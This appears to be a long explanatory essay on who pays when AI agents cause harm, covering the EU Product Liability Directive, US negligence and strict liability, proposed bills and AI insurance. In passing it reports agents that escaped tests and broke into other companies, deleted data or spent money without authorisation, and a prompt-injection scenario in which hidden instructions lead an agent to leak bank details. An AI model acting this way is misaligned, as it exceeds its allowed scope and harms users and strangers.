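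Under the Directive, software is a product whether or not the customer pays for it. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, extend this to software accessed over the internet and treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument about services would therefore probably fail in Europe. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer project that published such an agent would not be liable under it, but a company that sold a product containing the same code could be.

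A product is defective under the Directive if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the court decides what people are entitled to expect, so a product's bad reputation need not lower the standard. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, the other products likely to be connected to it, and its ability to keep learning after sale.

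Suppose a family uses an AI agent to tidy its online storage, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. In most product cases, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The agent's developer could not use this defence if the defect came from an update it had supplied or from its failure to supply one needed for safety. While it controls the software, the developer is also liable for defects that the software itself introduces later, which should include harmful behaviour the agent has learned from its users.

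The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, perhaps with the agent's log and the empty folders, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential and can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a vast record of a model's training.

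The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer does not comply, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the loss in ordinary use. Deleting photographs that nobody asked the agent to touch might well count as an obvious malfunction. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

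Another presumption applies when a claim's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the family still faces that difficulty after disclosure, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. This is a large concession to claimants who cannot explain why a model did what it did, although the developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

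The Directive allows people, but not companies, to claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The family could recover the cost of a specialist who tries to restore the photographs. Compensation for the sentimental loss would depend on national law.

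The developer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, or that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. The carelessness of another company, such as a storage provider that kept no backup, does not reduce what the developer owes the family. But a court could reduce or refuse compensation if the family had approved the deletion without reading the request. The developer cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service.

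These rules do not bind developers until member states write them into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), as updated on 17 August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws, and Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as having published bills. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* had described many states as making no progress. Until a state adopts the Directive, victims there cannot enforce it against a private company. They would have to rely on the older national law, which courts must read in line with the Directive as far as they can.

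The rules will also differ between countries. States may drop the defence for undiscoverable defects, as Finland's draft does, but Freeman and colleagues list nine that have chosen to keep it. Denmark's draft would let courts order defendants to compile new documents from information they already hold, which would help claimants make sense of a developer's training records. Finland would limit such orders to existing material.

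In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the new product rules. It would have helped people who sue for negligence and similar faults under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Business groups called the directive unnecessary alongside the product rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states, and it formally did so later that year. The withdrawal mainly affected companies and people with purely financial losses, who cannot use the product rules and would still have to prove fault without the directive's help.

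### What product law leaves out

Many of the losses agents cause are of these kinds. The table covers cases where a court has already found the agent defective, and it uses the AI LEAD Act as introduced.

| What the agent did | Ordinary American product law | AI LEAD Act | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a building's hot water too high and scalded a tenant | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Deleted a family's photographs | Doubtful | Probably covered | Covered |
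| Deleted a company's customer records | Doubtful | Harm covered, but the company could not sue | Not covered |
| Cancelled another shop's order | Not covered | Covered if the owner can sue as an individual | Not covered |

American courts disagree on whether data counts as property, so the outcome of product liability claims over data is uncertain. For purely financial loss, courts generally limit people to the claims they have under their contracts. That is reasonable when a business buys a machine that breaks down, since it could have negotiated a guarantee, but much less so when a shop loses an order because of a stranger's agent and never had a chance to negotiate with anyone.

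Product law also assumes that somebody sold or supplied the product. OpenAI was running its own agents in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so it was not supplying them to anyone. The AI LEAD Act covers systems that developers build for their own use, but a claimant alleging defective design would have to show what was wrong at the time of "sale or distribution". The Directive also applies when a company puts a product into service by using it commercially in the EU. Whether a test counts as commercial use is unclear, and the Directive would not cover a test that ran entirely in the United States. Someone harmed by an agent in testing will usually have to prove negligence, which is easier because one company chose the agent's task, access and safeguards.

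Sometimes the agent is sound and the deployer has set it up badly. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that could delete live data. The agent's developer could blame whoever left it there, but the usual reply is that a manufacturer has to design for foreseeable mistakes, and leaving credentials in a file is a very common one. The developer would have a much stronger defense if a florist had given a purchasing agent the wholesaler's administrator password. The florist would not be liable as a manufacturer, because handing over a password doesn't modify the agent, so the other shops would have to sue the florist for negligence.

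The defect requirement causes the most trouble when everyone knows about a danger and nobody can remove it. For example, developers have made agents more resistant to instructions hidden in web pages, but not immune. Suppose a florist's agent follows such instructions and sends customers' bank details to a thief. If no design available at the time would have stopped the attack at acceptable cost, the agent was not defective under the alternative design test. The customers could argue that the developer should not have sold the agent at all, but American courts reserve that argument for high-risk products that are of very little use, and businesses find agents useful.

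A European court would have slightly more room to hold the developer liable. The Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects does not protect a developer that knew about the danger, so the case would depend on how much safety people are entitled to expect. A judge could still decide that people are not entitled to a level of safety that no developer can achieve. The customers would then bear the loss, even though the developer knew when it sold the agent that a few attacks of this kind would succeed. They could recover from the developer only under a rule that did not require a defect.

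## Should developers pay even when they took reasonable care?

Strict liability would close the gap that product law leaves. If a florist's agent sent customers' bank details to a thief, the customers could recover from the agent's developer without showing that anyone was careless or that the agent was defective. They would still have to show that the agent caused a loss the law compensates. Some lawyers instead think negligence and product liability need only some adjustment.

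### Making do with existing law

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven, argues that most of the necessary rules already exist because today's agents are more like ordinary products than people assume. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, so it can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, and it can spread the cost through its prices. But users should answer for risks they understand. If a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway, it makes little sense to blame only the developer.

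Negligence law also has a rough economic test, named after the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant was careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The developer of the purchasing agent that never asked for confirmation would probably fail this test too. If asking for confirmation had cost $100,000 a year, more than the $60,000 of harm it would have prevented, the developer would have passed, and the victims of the same accidents would have received nothing.

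Herbosch accepts that carelessness and causation are hard to prove in cases involving AI, and suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, courts may award a share of the loss equal to the chance that it would have. If better testing would have prevented 40% of an agent's accidental deletions, a company that lost $100,000 worth of data would receive $40,000. Herbosch would also make developers strictly liable for flawed training data, by treating the flaws like manufacturing defects. Because a model learns most of its behaviour from training, a court that interpreted "flawed" broadly could apply strict liability to much of what agents do wrong.

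The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence at greater length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, but says that most scholars of AI liability disagree. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. It also covers situations that product law misses, such as when a developer secures its model so poorly that criminals steal it.

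Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because it rarely protects people against purely financial loss. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be serious wrongs if a person committed them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. That would bring negligence close to strict liability, but a developer with good evidence of its precautions would still pay nothing.

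*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also prefer existing liability law to new rules. They object to regulation, but that doesn't commit them to a negligence standard. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, since it makes no exception for creators who took care. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that is much more lenient toward developers. It would not hold them responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and it warns Congress against open-ended liability.

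Existing law may also be less settled than its supporters imply. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says it is still unclear whether AI companies have a legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm.

### Activities that stay dangerous however careful people are

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants developers to face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even when they took reasonable care. In an interview with AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he describes the risks of advanced AI as externalities, or harms to people outside any transaction with the developer. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would combine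 strict liability with compulsory insurance and, for risks too large to insure, punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss.

The comparison with blasting relies on a doctrine that goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay, although he had not been careless himself.

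American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous. Many courts use six factors from the second restatement of tort law: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The third restatement has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

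The likelihood and seriousness of harm vary widely between agents. An agent that books exercise classes can do little damage, while one that finds and exploits flaws in software might shut down a hospital's computers. But even when an agent is dangerous, the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money, as Porcaro (2026) concedes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. He thinks courts could extend it to such losses, especially when an attack on computers also causes physical damage.

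The strongest argument on Weil's side is that care can't remove the risk. For example, no developer can yet make an agent immune to hidden instructions. But Porcaro's main example, the break-in at Hugging Face, is weaker than he suggests. He writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to discover its involvement, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago. Proper maintenance and inspection would have prevented the leak, so the court held that negligence law could deal with it. A court could easily say the same about an agent that escaped from a badly secured test.

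How common the activity is depends on how a court defines it. Only a few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. Driving is not legally considered abnormally dangerous, partly because almost everyone does it and exposes everyone else to similar risks. Running an agent may soon be just as common. Weil's argument therefore depends on a court defining the activity as developing models rather than using them.

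That departs from how the doctrine usually works. A company that blasts rock is strictly liable for the damage, but the company that made its dynamite normally isn't, unless the dynamite was defective. American courts have also generally refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from using them. By the same reasoning, the user in Melbourne, not Anthropic, carried out the dangerous activity. Weil's supporters can reply that a dynamite manufacturer has no part in the explosion, whereas Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers every time a customer's agent uses it.

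The remaining factors probably matter less. Whether an activity suits its location is hard to apply to software, although testing a hacking agent with a live internet connection is a bit like storing explosives in a town. The usefulness of agents counts against strict liability under the older list.

Even if a court accepted all this, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), distant blasting frightened a rancher's mink so badly that they killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is not abnormally dangerous on account of the risk of frightening mink. If frontier agents are abnormally dangerous because they could disable a power grid, strict liability would not cover a lost place in a pilates class. The displaced gym-goer could not use the doctrine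 anyway, because Australia's High Court absorbed the *Rylands* rule into ordinary negligence in 1994.

### Too many runs

Strict liability could still be a good rule for legislators to adopt, even if it fits awkwardly with the case law. The main economic argument for it is about how much a developer does, rather than how carefully. The economist Steven Shavell set out the general theory in 1980, and Lior applied the argument to whoever controls an AI system.

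Suppose a developer can run its agents in five batches, starting with the most valuable. It takes every precaution that the Hand test requires, but each batch still causes strangers an expected harm of 3 units, where a unit could be a million dollars.

| Batch | Value to the developer | Expected harm to strangers | Net value of the batch | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
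| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 9 |

Under negligence, the careful developer pays for none of the accidents. Even the fifth batch earns it something, so it runs all five. It gains 24 and strangers lose 15, which leaves society 9 better off. Under strict liability, each batch costs the developer 3 in expected compensation, so it stops after the third. Those three batches are worth 21 and cause 9 of harm, which leaves society 12 better off. The developer's profit falls from 24 to 12, but strangers no longer bear any of the loss.

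Strict liability doesn't make this developer more careful. If another safeguard would cost 2 a batch and reduce the expected harm from 3 to 2, the Hand test would not require it. A strictly liable developer would not pay for it either, because that would mean spending 2 to save 1.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different levels of care only if courts misjudge what reasonable care requires, which seems quite likely with AI. A judge can tell whether a developer included a confirmation step, but can less easily tell whether it should have spent another six months on safer training methods. A strictly liable developer has a reason to make that decision well, because it must pay for the harm that results from a wrong choice.

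Liability also affects what developers try to find out. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks, and therefore wants regulation as well. Under negligence, studying a danger weakens a developer's defence, because the developer can no longer claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Strict liability would remove this part of the problem, since ignorance is no defence, but developers would still have a reason not to keep records that connect their models to an accident.

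The numbers also depend on the developer deciding how many agents run and being able to pay for the harm. Usually, customers decide how many agents run. If the developer charges for each task, it can add the expected cost of the harm to its price, and a florist may then stop leaving the agent on all night to save a few dollars. Under a flat monthly subscription, an extra run costs the florist nothing. Strict liability would then raise every customer's bill without discouraging the runs that do more harm than good, unless the developer also limited how much each customer could use the agent.

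### Who could sue under the new proposals

On 7 October 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This proposal is the closest of the recent ones to the rule in the example with five batches. A Senate bill on hacking by agents would keep a test much like negligence, making developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

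The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for states that the institute published alongside its product liability bill. It would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to weigh the six factors. But it applies only to catastrophes, which it defines as at least one of the following:

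- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models.

Anyone who suffers such harm could sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of discovering the injury. The state's attorney general could also sue for court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the case involves critical infrastructure. Claimants would have to prove that a frontier model caused the harm, but would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in its summary that proving negligence or a defect is impossible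 when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

The defendants would be companies that had trained a model using more than a set amount of computation. The draft suggests 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which takes a very large computing cluster. As under the institute's product liability bill, such a company could not use the model's autonomy as a defense, and its terms of service could not remove a victim's right to sue. The draft contains no exception for misuse by criminals. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download seems to get slightly easier terms, because the clause on such releases covers only reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years.

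The threshold excludes nearly every incident so far. The displaced gym-goer and PocketOS would have no claim under the ARCH Act, and strangers would still bear the cost of the many small accidents in the example with five batches. Because the Act adds up the deaths a developer's models cause in a year, the family of the thirtieth person killed would not know whether they had a claim until they learned whether seventy more people had died.

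A New Jersey bill, A5607, has no such threshold but protects a different group, chatbot users. It would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even when the providers took all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee in October 2026. Because its duty is owed to users, someone harmed by a stranger's agent would need another basis for a claim.

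### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they do to strangers but doesn't reward them for the good they do. A model that finds flaws in widely used software protects millions of people who never pay the developer. Herbosch similarly argues that heavy liability for early versions of a technology may lead developers to give up before its wider benefits arrive. Driverless cars, for example, may eventually prevent many accidents, but today's buyers pay mainly for a convenient ride.

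Such benefits can reverse the result of the example. If each batch is also worth 2 to people who don't pay for it, the total under negligence rises from 9 to 19, because the developer runs all five batches. Under strict liability, the developer still stops after three, and the total is 18. With these numbers, negligence gives the better result only when each batch is worth more than 1.5 to outsiders.

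Defenders of strict liability can reply that governments should pay for public benefits directly. If the government paid the developer 2 for each batch, the developer would run the fourth even under strict liability, and strangers would still receive compensation. Excusing developers from accident costs is an odd subsidy, because it is worth most to those whose agents do the most damage. But governments would have to measure the benefits and pay for them. If they don't, the objection to strict liability is strong for defensive security tools but much weaker for an agent that reorders flowers, since its owner gets most of the benefit.

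Strict liability might also leave the market to the largest companies. A start-up's agent might have a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The expected cost is only $200,000 a year, but a single accident would bankrupt the company. A firm with a hundred times as much business could expect about one such accident a year and budget for it.

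The ARCH Act responds by exempting everyone except frontier developers. Start-ups that build agents on someone else's model, businesses that deploy them, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would owe nothing under it unless a frontier developer controls them, though other laws would still apply. The Act would also cancel contracts in which smaller companies promise to cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute says frontier developers routinely demand such promises.

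This protects small firms, including careless ones. If a start-up connects a model with no defects to a power station and leaves out every safeguard, the model's developer would have to compensate the victims of the blackout under the Act. The start-up would face only an ordinary negligence claim. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to supervise its business customers or refuse the riskier ones. Whether that is good depends on how well a developer can judge a power station's safeguards from a distance.

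The most convincing objection to strict liability without limits is that developers would have to pay when other people misuse their models. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. He also imagines one that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Almost nobody thinks the developer should pay in either case merely because it released a useful tool. Herbosch adds that users have less reason to be careful if the developer pays for their recklessness.

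But misuse doesn't always excuse whoever created the danger. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court still held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. Explosives are dangerous to keep partly because criminals might use them. The same reasoning could apply to a model that can plan an attack on a water supply, but hardly to a programming tutor. The Institute for Law & AI warned in testimony to the Senate that existing law does too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

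Legislators could also make liability without fault depend on who chose the harmful act. If a user tells an agent to steal from a digital wallet, the user chose the theft, and a court can apply negligence law to decide whether the developer should have done more to prevent it. If the user asks for something harmless and the agent decides to harm a stranger to get it, nobody has misused the agent. If the Melbourne agent cancelled the reservation before its user asked to move up the queue, the misuse objection would be a weak defence for Anthropic against a claim for that cancellation.

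## Insurance, compensation funds and agents with their own assets

Liability compensates victims only if the defendant has money, whether or not the law requires proof of fault. A two-person start-up can build an agent on another company's model and connect it to thousands of customers' accounts, so the agent can cause more harm than the firm can pay for. Shavell showed in 1986 that such a "judgment-proof" firm will take too little care because it cannot lose more than it owns. Insurance, compensation funds and agents that hold their own money could all make more money available to victims, but not all of them would make accidents less likely.

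### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm with assets of $1 million has an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year. A precaution that halved the chance would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, well above its annual cost of $200,000. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $5,000 a year, from $10,000 to $5,000. Strict liability doesn't change this calculation. If the accident happens, the victims recover at most 1% of what they lost.

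Legislators could require the firm to buy insurance. The table shows the firm's annual premium if the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| What the law requires | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $10,000 | $205,000 | No |
| $100 million of cover, priced to the firm's risk | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | Yes |
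| $100 million of cover at a flat $750,000 | $750,000 | $950,000 | No |
| $25 million of cover, priced to the firm's risk | $260,000 | $330,000 | No |

Full cover restores the firm's incentive to take the precaution if the premium depends on risk, because the precaution then cuts the premium by $500,000. Full cover at a flat rate compensates victims just as well, but it removes even the small incentive the firm had before, because the insurer charges the same whether or not the firm takes care.

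The amount of cover also matters, as the last row shows. With a $25 million limit, the precaution saves the firm only $125,000 in premiums and $5,000 of its own expected loss. On these figures, the limit would have to be at least $39 million for the precaution to pay for itself. If a legislature required less cover than that, victims would still get more money than with no insurance, but the firm would be no more careful.

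Full cover also shows whether the business is worth running, because even the careful firm pays $700,000 a year and will have to close if its agent doesn't earn that much. This is harsh on start-ups, but without insurance the strangers their agents might harm bear most of that cost.

### Self-driving cars, nuclear reactors and the European Parliament

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate the victims of an accident the car causes while driving itself. Victims need not prove that the car was defective or that anybody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Compensation for death and injury is unlimited, while compensation for property damage is capped at £1.2 million per accident. A policy can exclude the owner's injuries if the owner failed to install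 an update they knew was critical for safety, but the insurer must still pay a pedestrian the car hits.

This spares the victim the hardest question, whether the software or something else caused the crash, and leaves it for two companies that can afford experts to argue about later.

Copying the scheme for AI agents would be difficult. Cars have number plates, and British drivers already had to be insured. Britain still needs the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers fund, to compensate victims of drivers who are uninsured or leave the scene. A scheme for agents would need a register, a similar fund for agents that nobody can trace, or both. It would also have to cover more than injury and property damage to help someone like the displaced gym-goer in Melbourne.

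The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers much larger accidents, at American nuclear power stations. Each large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a share afterwards, up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors and a small surcharge for legal costs, the two layers total about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Operators have never paid into the second layer.

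Each operator pays for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to watch how the others run their reactors. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The cap weakens this incentive because victims or taxpayers bear any loss above $16 billion.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that the companies that build the most advanced models could insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, while governments cover the largest disasters. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars but not much more. They point out that insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which halted large building projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in.

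A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If six companies had to raise $16 billion after an accident, each would owe about $2.7 billion, and the accident might well frighten the investors they would ask for the money.

The European Parliament has twice proposed compulsory insurance. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider an insurance scheme for robots, similar to car insurance, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund might receive limited liability in return, and a public register would link each robot to its fund.

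The Parliament's more precise proposal of October 2020 would have made anyone operating a high-risk AI system strictly liable and required them to insure. It would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that led to financial loss. People harmed in the same incident would have shared these sums. Such low caps would leave the firm in the example with almost no reason to pay for the precaution. The Commission never proposed compulsory insurance, and its abandoned AI Liability Directive only left the question to a later review.

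### Immunity for audited developers, and no-fault funds

Governments could also reward careful developers with protection from lawsuits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines two such American bills. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to audit AI developers. A developer that passed would have a defence against claims in California for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers that publish detailed information about their systems. If a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relied on a system that made a mistake, the professional would be liable instead of the developer.

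Haykel doubts that audits are reliable enough for this. The auditors would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient, and the attorney general might not have the expertise to notice. A thorough audit could be out of date within weeks. The report also cites OpenAI's agent Operator, which in February 2025 spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without asking him. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against this and had cleared the agent for limited release.

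One of Haykel's compromises would give audited developers immunity only from lawsuits by their customers, who chose to use the agent. Strangers, who made no such choice, could still sue. But this immunity may not persuade many developers to accept an audit, because their terms of service often already limit what they owe customers. Another compromise would cap the damages a certified developer has to pay. This is a stronger incentive, but it brings back the judgment-proof problem. Liability capped at $1 million gives a rich developer no more reason to prevent a $100 million accident than it gives a firm that owns only $1 million.

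A no-fault fund replaces the lawsuit. The victim shows that an agent caused a loss the fund covers, and the fund pays whether or not anyone was careless. Haykel's examples include the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A tax on vaccines finances it. The rate is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, whatever the manufacturer's safety record. A similar levy on agents would have the same weakness as the flat premium of $750,000. The federal oil spill fund, another of Haykel's examples, avoids that weakness by paying victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then pursuing the polluter for the money.

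Another problem with voluntary funds is that the safest developers would stay out to avoid subsidising the others, so contributions would rise or payouts would fall. Haykel suggests starting with narrow trials, such as a fund for unauthorised payments by financial agents. Bank records would show what each victim had lost, whereas a fund covering places in pilates classes would first have to value them.

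### What insurers sell now

Until recently, many businesses had unplanned insurance against AI accidents. Their general liability, professional and cyber policies didn't mention AI, so the ordinary terms applied. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, which would include almost every agent running on a language model.

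Some insurers have written exclusions of their own. According to Carrier Management (2026), W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to policies for company directors and professional errors, and reportedly excludes even a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content came from an AI. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms insurers filed. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers in Australia have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions.

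How many policies will contain AI exclusions is still unclear. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that she expects insurers to adopt them quickly, but that some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium because customers will resist broad exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

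Cyber insurers are moving less uniformly. Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) reports that Beazley, a large insurer, has confirmed that its cyber cover includes AI. Beazley is also among the insurers reviewing their policy wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) explains that insurers are unsure whether an agent acting by itself counts as an attacker under policies written with human hackers in mind.

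A few specialists now sell cover for AI itself. In January 2026 Armilla AI (2026), whose policies have backing from the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on the market at $50 million, which they say is a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users will need. The firm in the example needs a limit of $39 million before the precaution is worth buying, so it would buy the precaution with a $50 million limit but not with a $25 million one.

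Insurers rarely publish prices for this cover. Trout and colleagues call it expensive, hard to get and often narrow. They also cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated cover against the risks of generative AI. That shows some demand, but it is weak evidence that buyers would accept the actual price.

From 1 January 2027 the American insurer Cowbell will sell a separate policy for businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or being manipulated by an attacker. Much of the policy covers the business's own losses, such as payments the agent sent to a thief or charges it ran up while stuck in a loop. The policy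 can also cover claims by other people for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage.

A florist could therefore claim for money that its purchasing agent lost. It is less clear whether the policy would pay another shop whose order the agent had cancelled, because the claims by outsiders that Insurance Journal lists don't include purely financial loss. The Melbourne man probably didn't have useful cover either, because home insurance often includes liability to strangers, but usually only for injury and property damage.

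Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers specialise in different risks. Some emphasise models whose performance declines over time, while others emphasise false answers, copyright or deepfakes. They relied on insurers' public statements rather than the contracts, and acknowledge that this probably makes the cover look wider than it is.

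### Shared models, missing data and careless customers

Insurance works best when accidents are independent of one another. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $10 million, and will hardly ever see more than 130, so a premium a little above $1,000 is enough. Now suppose instead that all 10,000 run their agents on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every agent fail at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.

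The AI market looks more like the second case than insurers would want. Trout and colleagues report that businesses get more than 80% of their models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new obstacle to insuring AI, since most of the others have precedents in older kinds of insurance.

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. This would protect insurers but leave businesses without cover for the part of the agent they control least. It would also cause disputes, because without good records it may be impossible to tell whether the model failed or the business set the agent up badly.

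Policies also have to define what counts as a single loss. If one fault in a florist's agent cancels orders from 40 shops and costs each shop $50,000, a policy that pays up to $1 million per loss would cover the full $2 million if these were 40 losses, but only half if they were one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments similarly depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two.

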